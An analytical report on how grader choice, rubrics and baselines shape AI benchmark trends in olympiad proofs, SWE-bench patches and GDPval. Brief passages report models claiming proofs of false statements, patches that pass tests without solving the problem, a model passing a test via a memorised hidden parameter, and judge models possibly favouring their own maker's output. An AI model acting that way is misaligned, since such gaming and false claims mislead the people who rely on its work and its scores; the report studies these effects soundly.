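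Human review barely changed the jury's totals. The change of 0.6 points for Gemini and Claude is a single mark out of 168, if each model again made four attempts. However, the reviewers weren't working independently, because they could see the judges' explanations. On the two geometry problems, where many proofs ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the three judges had together caught every error, so the scores would not reflect any error that all three missed.

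### Could the new graders explain the jump?

A lenient jury could explain some of this rise, but not all of it, even if its error matched the worst model-grading error on the 2025 proofs. In that case, o3-mini gave QwQ-32B 23.8 points out of 42 where the human judges gave 1.2, which was 54 percentage points too high. If the 2026 jury had overrated GPT-5.4 by as much, the corrected score would be 41%, still higher than any model scored on USAMO 2025.

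The jury also continued to fail many proofs. Step 3.5 Flash, a weaker model, scored 45% on the same problems. The Putnam result doesn't depend on the jury, because the contest's own graders scored the solutions using the rubrics they had used for students. They gave a system built on DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale a score that would have put it among the top three human entrants. The graders knew the solutions were AI-written, but not which model had written each one.

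USAMO 2026 may have been easier than USAMO 2025, which could explain some of the rise but is very unlikely to explain 65 points of it.

The change of graders does matter for smaller differences. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47% in 2026, 17 points more than DeepSeek-R1's 30% in 2025. That gap is smaller than Gemini's error when it marked Claude's proofs alone, and the problems were different too. The two scores alone are not enough to conclude that Claude writes better proofs than R1 did.

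The gap between models still depends on the format. Claude Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.4 by only 4 points on MathArena's final-answer contests, 78% to 82%, but by 48 points on the proofs. GPT-5.4 now scores higher on proofs than on final answers, largely because the final-answer average includes very hard problems such as those in Apex.

### What counts as a complete proof?

Later tests used different standards for how much a proof may leave out. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes its authors' test on the six problems of IMO 2026. A proof earned 7 points only if the argument was complete, and 0 if any step the argument depended on was unproven. A leading model audited each proof, always a different model from the one that wrote it, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

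Only Claude Fable 5 completed the contest, and none of the other models solved Problem 3 in any of 18 runs. The test also compared harnesses, the software that runs a model through a long task. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, scored 20.7 out of 42 in its maker's harness and 32.0 in AutoFyn, which the testers built. The model was the same in both, so readers of a chart of scores by release date could easily mistake this gain of 27 percentage points for progress between generations.

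First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research, used a looser standard. For its second round, in June 2026, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review the proofs, a job that takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, the equivalent of a journal's "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were borderline, so the final scores depended partly on chance. On a set of ten problems, the decision on one such answer changes the score by ten percentage points.

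A proof with a small, fixable gap could therefore pass at First Proof and get 0 under the AutoFyn standard. Both standards are reasonable. Research mathematicians often skip routine steps that their readers can fill in, so *QEDBench* (2026), a study of automated grading for university-level proofs, marks every proof against two rubrics, one of which permits a missing step if a specialist would find it trivial. Anyone comparing proof scores from two years needs to know who the graders were each year and which rule on missing steps they followed.

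### How closely do proof graders agree?

In Ma and colleagues' ProofBench dataset, 41% of the proofs were marked by more than one expert. In 87.5% of cases, the experts' marks were within one point of each other on the 0–7 scale. The experts had calibrated together beforehand and had a marking scheme for each problem.

Judge models came close to this only with the right materials. The best single setup, o3 with both a reference solution and a marking scheme, was within a point of the experts' mark 76.5% of the time, and its average mark was almost the same as theirs. Without those materials, o3 was within a point 49.5% of the time and marked 0.9 points too high on average. GPT-4o, an older model, marked 2.6 points too high under the same conditions.

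If a lab replaced GPT-4o with o3 as its grader and gave neither a marking scheme, average marks on the same proofs would fall by 1.7 points out of 7. That is 24 percentage points, enough to hide a large improvement in the models being tested.

Raw agreement rates overstate how well models mark proofs as pass or fail. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared judge models with human experts on 200 olympiad proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts 85.5% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is free to download, agreed 87.5% of the time at about a hundredth of the cost. But the experts failed most of the proofs, so a judge that failed every one would have agreed with them 71.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 for Claude and 0.72 for GPT-OSS.

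Grayzel also ran the cheaper judges on a full set of 1,000 proofs. The published figures are enough to work out how many proofs each judge passed:

| Judge | Agreement with humans | Kappa | Share of proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | – | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 0.72 | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84% | 0.67 | 42% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80% | 0.60 | 51% |

Switching the judge model from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS changes the pass rate by 8 points, even though the two differ by only 3 points in agreement. Switching from DeepSeek to Gemma changes the pass rate by 17 points. The pass rate matters more than agreement for measuring a trend, but papers on judge models usually put agreement first.

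Requiring all three judges to pass a proof made the marking stricter, but human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

### Turning proofs into a machine-scored task

One way to avoid marking difficult proofs is to ask for a proof of something false. MathArena's BrokenArXiv benchmark takes claims that recent papers have refuted and asks models to prove them. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge model only has to check whether the answer claims one. On the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 answers, a big change from 2025 models. The benchmark tests honesty about proofs, though, and a model that always gave up would get two thirds of the points.

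Proof checkers go further and verify the proof itself. In Lean, the most widely used one in AI research, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The program either accepts or rejects the proof, with no partial credit, and its strictness doesn't vary between runs.

MathArena's ArXivLean benchmark works this way. Its September 2026 edition has 53 theorems from recent research papers. The model receives each theorem in ordinary language and in Lean, and must write a proof that Lean accepts. A second program checks that the model has not changed the theorem into an easier one.

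| Model | ArXivMath (final answers), September 2026 | ArXivLean (formal proofs), September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 47.2% |

The order is exactly reversed. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Claude's coding skill may give it an edge, since a Lean proof is also a program. A model could find a correct proof and fail to write it in Lean, so a low score here doesn't mean that the model can't prove theorems. The sample is also small. Claude proved 25 of the 53 theorems and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 19, and a different set of 53 might have narrowed or reversed the gap.

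With Lean, scores don't depend on how strict a grader is, but people still choose the theorems. An author with Lean experience checks that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper, and keeps only theorems whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean. Without that filter, models score near zero. The team plans to relax it in future editions to make the benchmark harder, so scores may then fall even if no model has got worse.

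## Software: automated tests and maintainers' reviews

Software allows a cleaner comparison of grading formats than exams or mathematics contests, because a program and a person can grade the same piece of work. The program runs tests on a patch, a proposed change to a project's code. In an open-source project, the maintainers, who look after the code, then decide whether to merge the patch into the project. They want the patch to work, but also to be readable and follow the project's conventions.

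The research organisation METR (2026) compared automated tests with maintainers' reviews in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch.) Maintainers accepted far fewer patches than passed the tests, and that result is solid. Their acceptance rate also seemed to rise more slowly than the test pass rate from model to model, but the evidence for this is weak.

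### Who reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). By Simon Willison's count, the benchmark has 95 issues, or problem reports, from these projects (44 from Sphinx, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest).

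Epoch AI had already run many models on the benchmark, and METR took the patches of five of them:

| Model | Released | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 |

The maintainers reviewed these 265 patches and 31 others that had failed the tests, 296 in all. METR's main results count every patch that failed the tests as rejected, and METR used the 31 extra reviews to check this assumption. Those reviews covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them.

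METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches for the same set of issues. The projects had originally merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them.

The reviews took place on GitHub, as they normally would. METR did not tell the reviewers where a patch came from, though some may have recognised the human ones. It deleted leftover debugging files and asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the models. But each model had only one attempt, while human developers usually get feedback and revise.

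This design suits a question about trends mainly because the same people graded old and new models in the same study, so a harsh reviewer would have lowered the scores of all five models. METR also checked whether reviewers became harsher or more lenient when they saw an issue again, and found no sign of either.

### How much more slowly did acceptance rise?

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 19 to 30 points, so sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

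METR then fitted a straight line to each set of scores by release date. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Here the same range runs from −1 to 21, which includes no difference at all. METR calls this weak evidence, and its other versions of the analysis show why:

| Version | Average gap | Gap in yearly gain | Standard error of the gap in yearly gain |
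|---|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |

"Adjusted" scores account for the 68% acceptance rate of human patches, as explained below. In scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers, acceptance rose faster than the test score. For Sphinx and pytest, the result depends entirely on one reviewer's judgement.

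The "leading models" version leaves out GPT-5, which did not have the top score when it came out. The two adjusted averages, 24.2 with GPT-5 and 20.6 without it, imply that GPT-5's gap was nearly 39 points. GPT-5 was also one of the newest models in the sample, so it lowers the end of the acceptance line. But it is the only OpenAI model of the five, so its poor result may reflect how OpenAI trained it more than progress over time.

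Maintainers' acceptance of patches grew more slowly than the test score in percentage points, but not in proportion to its average. Based on METR's published differences, the test score averaged about 58% and rose about 28 points a year, while unadjusted acceptance averaged about 23% and rose about 12.5 points a year. Relative to these averages, the test score grew by 49% a year and acceptance by 55%. Points are the better unit for predicting how many more patches maintainers would merge, but they are a poor basis for claiming that models improved only at passing tests.

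METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. The maintainers' figures for the five models, in order of release, were 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes. METR does not claim a trend in these figures, and they do not justify claiming one.

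### Dividing by the human baseline

METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Dividing by 0.68 multiplies every maintainer score, and the slope, by about 1.47, so the yearly gain in acceptance rises from 12.5 points to 18.4. The test scores don't change, because every human patch passes the tests. The gap in yearly gain therefore shrinks from 15.5 points to 9.6. That takes it from more than three standard errors to less than two, so the difference in trend that METR found is statistically significant only without the division.

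The division gives the right answer if reviewers reject 32% of acceptable patches, human and AI alike, for reasons unrelated to quality, and never accept a bad one. Some evidence suggests the rejections were partly a matter of taste. Reviewers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected ones must have been close to mergeable.

After the adjustment, about 58% of the AI patches that passed the tests count as acceptable. This figure assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch, which is less likely. If they also accept one bad patch in ten, the true figure is about 51%.

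The projects' standards may also have risen since they merged the human patches, which would be rubric drift. The 68% would then reflect stricter standards rather than noise, and the unadjusted rate would better indicate what the projects would merge today. The adjusted rate still seems fairer for comparing trends, because human work then scores 100% on both scales.

The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human patches. Its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the average gap varies from 16 to 30 points, so it remains under any reasonable baseline. The gap in yearly gain varies from 5 to 13 points.

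Human work also fails review in real projects. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 65% of human pull requests meant to make code faster and 57% of those by AI agents. This gap is much smaller than the one in METR's study, but real merges often come after feedback. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites findings that projects merge most pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, nearly half of them only after people revise the code, and that most AI-written pull requests get no human review at all. A high merge rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how a careful reviewer would grade the first draft.

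### Did merge rates stop rising in 2025?

A blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, drew a much stronger conclusion from METR's data, that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year". The post uses only the merge rates, not the test scores, and reports a possible step up in late 2024 and a flat line from early 2025 onwards.

To check this impression, the post used leave-one-out cross-validation. This means removing one model, fitting a line to the other four, predicting the missing score, and repeating the process for each model. The measure is the average squared error, so lower is better. Its square root gives the size of a typical miss:

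| Shape of the trend | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steady upward slope | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step up, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| Flat throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The step and the slope are both wrong by about 11 points per prediction. The step is closer by only about half a point, which is a tiny difference to base such a claim on.

The flat line that won the cross-validation comparison is also a problem for the argument, because it implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR saw a large increase in accepted patches between the two, and the post itself describes a step there. With five data points, cross-validation tends to favour simple shapes because there is too little data to estimate more complicated ones. It would probably do so even if the true trend were rising.

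The author also chose the step after looking at the plot, which gives it an unfair advantage over a straight line. Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comes before the step. When the test leaves that model out, no data remains to set the height of the lower level, so the prediction for that model has to come from somewhere else.

Steady growth could easily have looked flat in this data. The supposedly flat stretch covers the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At METR's unadjusted rate of 12.5 points a year, the acceptance rate would have risen by about 7 points in that time. But with 95 issues per model and around a quarter of patches accepted, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 12 points.

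The test scores levelled off as well. Of the 95 issues, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. If progress really slowed in mid-2025, it slowed in both formats, at least on these issues.

Readers who replied to the post also objected to the choice of models. Three of the five are from Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet line, and GPT-5 comes from another company. Without GPT-5, the yearly gain in adjusted acceptance is roughly 24 points, not far below the gain in test scores. Others pointed out that getting code merged without human feedback is a high standard even for people.

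The post is right that METR's upward slope depends heavily on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight months before the next model. Without it, these data can't show whether merge rates rose or stayed flat in 2025.

"Over a year" also goes beyond the data, since the newest model METR tested dates from September 2025 and its note from March 2026. The post acknowledges that people reported another jump with models released between those dates, but points out that people had said the same throughout 2025 and that nobody had since measured merge rates as carefully. That is a good reason to be sceptical of the reports, but a lack of measurements is not evidence of a plateau.

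### Improvement that a merge rate misses

The reviewers also gave a main reason for each rejection. From most to least serious, the reasons were that the patch did not solve the problem, that it broke other code, and that its code quality was poor, such as clumsy style or ignoring the project's conventions. These reasons show changes across model generations that a yes-or-no score leaves out.

METR reports a minimal improvement in the merge rate from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. But on a substantial number of issues, the result changed from failing the tests to being rejected for code quality alone. The merge rate counts both results as zero, even though a patch that fixes the bug in poorly written code needs only tidying and one that doesn't fix it may have to be redone from scratch.

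From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. So during the months that Entropic Thoughts calls flat, Anthropic's models first got better at fixing bugs and then at writing clean code.

Reviewers accepted more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. GPT-5 wrote much lower-quality code than the Anthropic models, which helps explain the large gap between its test results and its reviews.

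METR also tried a more lenient pass mark. Reviewers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, and METR counted every patch above 80% as a success. The scores were still about half the test scores and rose about 10 points a year more slowly, so the gap isn't just due to fussiness over the last details. Because this version still has a cut-off, a patch that improves from 30% to 75% adds nothing to the score. Comparing the models' average ratings would be a more sensitive way to look for progress.

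### An earlier study in which no patch was good enough

METR had already run a smaller study with one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The model passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a project could merge without changes.

Only four of those 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one was missing part of the core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The original developers needed 1.3 hours on average for a whole task, so even the flawed patches may have saved some work.

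The March 2026 study included the same model, and reviewers accepted some of the model's patches. Putting the two results on one chart would show progress where there was none. The earlier tasks were much bigger, with human patches averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The earlier reviewers also penalised missing tests, which the later ones ignored. The earlier sample of four patches was also very small. If reviewers would accept 39% of patches that pass the tests, the unadjusted average in the later study, they would still reject all four 14% of the time.

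### Faults in the tests themselves

The automated tests have flaws too. Of the 82 flawed problems in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 49 had tests that required details the task didn't mention, and 26 had tests that checked for extra features. One task, for example, describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three, so a model can fix the bug described and still fail.

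These 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, even if the other 418 were perfect. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's report of February 2026. At least part of that slowdown therefore probably came from the tests' ceiling rather than a limit of the models.

Memorised solutions, by contrast, raise scores. The projects are public, so models may have seen the human fixes in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of a fix or a problem description word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter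 from the software's release notes.

This kind of knowledge could make test scores rise faster than maintainers' grades, because remembering the name of a hidden parameter passes a test without improving the code. The effect on METR's study is harder to guess, because a model that had memorised the whole human fix would probably have done well with the maintainers too.

The software around the model also affects its results. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its testing setup in February 2026, and the models it re-ran scored significantly higher. METR used patches from before the upgrade. With the newer setup, the same models would probably have passed more tests, and maintainers would perhaps have approved more of their patches.

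OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With about 30% of the tasks broken, even a model that solved every sound one would have had to pass a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. A higher score at that level therefore no longer clearly indicates better programming. Human engineers were more than twice as likely as OpenAI's automated reviewers to find tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

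### FrontierCode: a rubric written by maintainers

Maintainers' reviews are slow and expensive, so few people will repeat METR's study for every new model. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to avoid this problem by having maintainers write down their standards in advance. They built the FrontierCode benchmark at Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

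Each task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. A patch that meets all the blockers gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including those for style. Programs check most of the criteria that have a definite answer. They run tests, check that the patch leaves unrelated files alone, and run the model's own tests on the original faulty code, where those tests should fail. A judge model grades readability and design. On some tasks, a language model also adapts the tests to the names used in the patch, so that a correct fix doesn't fail for naming a function differently.

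The score is a prediction of what a maintainer would decide, but no maintainer reads the finished patches. It depends partly on a judge model, and it turns a maintainer's preferences into fixed rules. For example, one task requires a new function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but the rules required the function for the whole message, so the patch got no credit. A human reviewer might have asked for a small correction and then merged it.

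Each task's writers tested its criteria with two solutions, a deliberately bad one that should fail and a valid but unusual one that should pass. According to Lu and colleagues, FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro does.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1, and tasks have 43% more blockers. Cognition published results for the same eight models on both versions:

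| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The models were the same, but every score fell by 9 to 27 points. The gap between the best and worst model grew from 11 points to 28.

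The extra blockers may explain part of this. Suppose a task goes from 7 blockers to 10, an increase of 43%, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others. A model that meets each blocker 98% of the time would see its pass rate fall from 87% to 82%, while one that meets each blocker 90% of the time would see it fall from 48% to 35%. Stricter rules therefore lower the weaker model's pass rate more, even if the tasks stay the same size.

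A chart that mixed benchmark versions could show a gain or a decline, depending on which scores it used. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks of the original benchmark, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% on version 2.0 would look like a huge gain over the first score, a moderate gain over the second and a decline from the third. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* avoids this problem by using only version 1.1 results and listing version 2.0 separately.

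Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on version 2.0 in November 2026, at 49.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the 49.1% is not the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

The comparison with Carbon is also imperfect, because Fable ran at a very high effort setting, which lets the model work longer on each task, and Carbon ran at a medium one. More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. At its maximum setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

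## Professional work: expert comparisons and automated graders

The maintainers in METR's study judged each patch on its own, whereas in GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, an expert in the relevant occupation compares an AI's work with a human professional's and judges which is better. GDPval scores have risen steeply from one model generation to the next, so human grading does not by itself produce a flat trend.

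To build *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors, with an average of 14 years of experience. Each turned a piece of real work into a task with a request, any reference files, and a finished deliverable such as a report or a spreadsheet. The team's conference poster, also titled *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), shows a task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn detailed instructions and screenshots into a branded PDF guide to handling reservations.

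The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from a public subset of 220. These tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks them, and explains the ranking in writing. One comparison takes over an hour. Each model tried every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for 1,980 comparisons per model.

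This design removes much of the effect of grader severity, because a harsh grader is harsh on both deliverables. The professional's deliverable also gives successive models the same standard to beat. The blinding was imperfect, though, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

### Win rates from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

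In the original paper, GPT-4o beat the professional in 12.5% of comparisons, o4-mini in 29.1%, o3 in 35.2% and GPT-5 in 39.0%. OpenAI's later announcements mostly use a more generous measure, which counts a tie as a success:

| Model | Wins or ties | Result published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | December 2025 |
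| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | April 2026 |

The GPT-4o figure comes from Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries* (2025), and the last three come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The evidence that human graders can register a steep rise comes mainly from the results up to GPT-5.2, for which OpenAI says the judges were human experts.

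How much GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 depends heavily on the treatment of ties. The appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three versions:

| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 32.1 |
| No ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 23.9 |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 14.3 |

Subtracting clear wins from wins or ties shows that ties rose from 3.3% of comparisons to 21.1%, which accounts for more than half of the 32-point headline gain. The extra ties could reflect real progress, since a model that used to lose to a professional and now draws has improved. They could also mean that graders had become more willing to call a tie, and the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

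Epoch AI plots wins by default on its GDPval page and offers wins plus ties as an option, so the same two models can look 14 or 32 points apart, depending on the measure.

Even the smallest of the three gains is hard to attribute to chance. If the nine comparisons on each task gave no more information than one, the standard error of the difference would still be under 5 points. But some of the gain may not come from a better model. GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran it at the highest effort setting available there. Patwardhan and colleagues had already raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points just by telling it to check its work and its page layouts.

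### The top of the scale

The score rose by only 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. If OpenAI still made 1,980 comparisons per model and all of them were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. But such a small rise doesn't show that progress had stopped, because the score has little room to rise when a model already wins or ties 85% of the time.

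Patwardhan and colleagues list "no upper limit" among the benchmark's advantages because stronger models can replace the human deliverable as the baseline. Comparing models with one another also removes the upper limit. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version called GDPval-AA and reports results in Elo points. On this scale, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 1,748 points for the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. That 254-point lead corresponds to winning 81% of comparisons.

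A rough calculation shows how differently the two scales would display that step. Winning 81% of the time means odds of about 4.3 to 1. GPT-5.5's 84.9% against professionals means odds of about 5.6 to 1. If the odds simply multiply, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 96% against professionals, a rise of 11 points. For a model starting at 50%, the same improvement would be a rise of 31 points. (The real figures would differ, because GDPval allows ties and the two versions needn't have the same graders.)

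Fewer public results have since appeared on the original scale. OpenAI's results table for GPT-5.6 includes the Elo figures but no wins-or-ties figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval. Artificial Analysis has also moved GDPval-AA from version 2 to 2.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, so the newest Elo figures may not be comparable with July's.

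OpenAI still uses the benchmark in research. Its paper *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines whether business departments shifted more of their requests to the newest models when GDPval scores for their kind of work had risen more. They tended to, but the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so this is at best a hint that higher GDPval scores reflect something users notice.

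### How often the graders agreed

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 for agreement if they choose the same winner, 0 if they choose opposite winners, and 0.5 if one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. On this measure, experts averaged 70.8% agreement with one another. An automated grader that OpenAI built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts.

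The paper describes the automated grader as only 5 points behind the experts. This comparison overstates the grader's performance because it ignores chance agreement. Two graders who each preferred the model at random in 35% of comparisons would agree 54.5% of the time. The experts' agreement is about 16 points above that level and the automated grader's is about 11, so the grader's agreement beyond chance is roughly two thirds of a second expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues decided against Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, because their verdicts include ties, but a weighted kappa would have handled ties adequately.

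Agreement was highest for the weakest models and lower for the stronger ones. The authors think weak deliverables are easier to tell from a professional's, but some of the decline reflects a fall in chance agreement. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases, because both would usually choose the professional. At GPT-5's 39%, they would agree in only 52%. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve even if the experts are as careful as before.

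In a follow-up check, OpenAI showed other experts deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, and in about 23% of ratings the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. This is close to what the 71% agreement rate between experts predicts. If experts disagree in 29% of comparisons, then in about half of those, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader chose the professional and the second chose the model. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so a second expert would be expected to prefer its version in about 24% of those losses (14.5 divided by 61).

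In the same check, another 29% or so of the ratings called GPT-5's losing deliverable bad or catastrophic (about 3% catastrophic), and most of the rest called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. A win rate counts all of these as losses, so a model that improved from unusable work to usable but second-best work would score no higher, as with METR's merge rate.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts less on the company's own stronger models than on models from other companies, where its agreement came closest to the experts' agreement with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that language models often favour their own output. Lower agreement doesn't show which way the grader erred, but if it favoured OpenAI's models, it would have inflated their progress. OpenAI still recommends human experts, and it excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because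 the grader could not score them reliably, including some that need internet access or software in languages other than Python.

### How grading errors shrink a gain

Errors that favour neither side also distort a win rate. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the model's work really is better, and a the probability that a grader picks the better work. The grader prefers the model either by being right when the model is better or by being wrong when it is worse:

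observed win rate = a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·w

The observed gain is therefore the true gain multiplied by 2a − 1. This factor is 1 when graders are perfect (a = 1) and 0 when they guess at random (a = 0.5), which gives every model an observed win rate of 50%.

The rate at which graders agree gives an estimate of a, the probability that a grader is right. Two independent graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1 − a)². An agreement rate of 0.71 gives a ≈ 0.82 and a shrinkage factor (2a − 1) of about 0.65. A true rise from 50% to 80% then looks like a rise from 50% to 69%.

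By the same reasoning, the automated grader's accuracy is about 0.74, since it agrees 66% of the time with experts whose accuracy is 0.82. Its shrinkage factor is about 0.48, so the same rise would appear as one from 50% to 65%. If a company graded its old model with experts and its new one with the automated grader, the chart would understate the real improvement by about 4 points.

Majority voting reduces the shrinkage in the measured rise, but collecting more comparisons doesn't, because every comparison is affected in the same way. If three independent experts grade each deliverable and the majority decides, the verdict is right 92% of the time, and the measured rise is from 50% to 75%. GDPval already has three experts grading each attempt.

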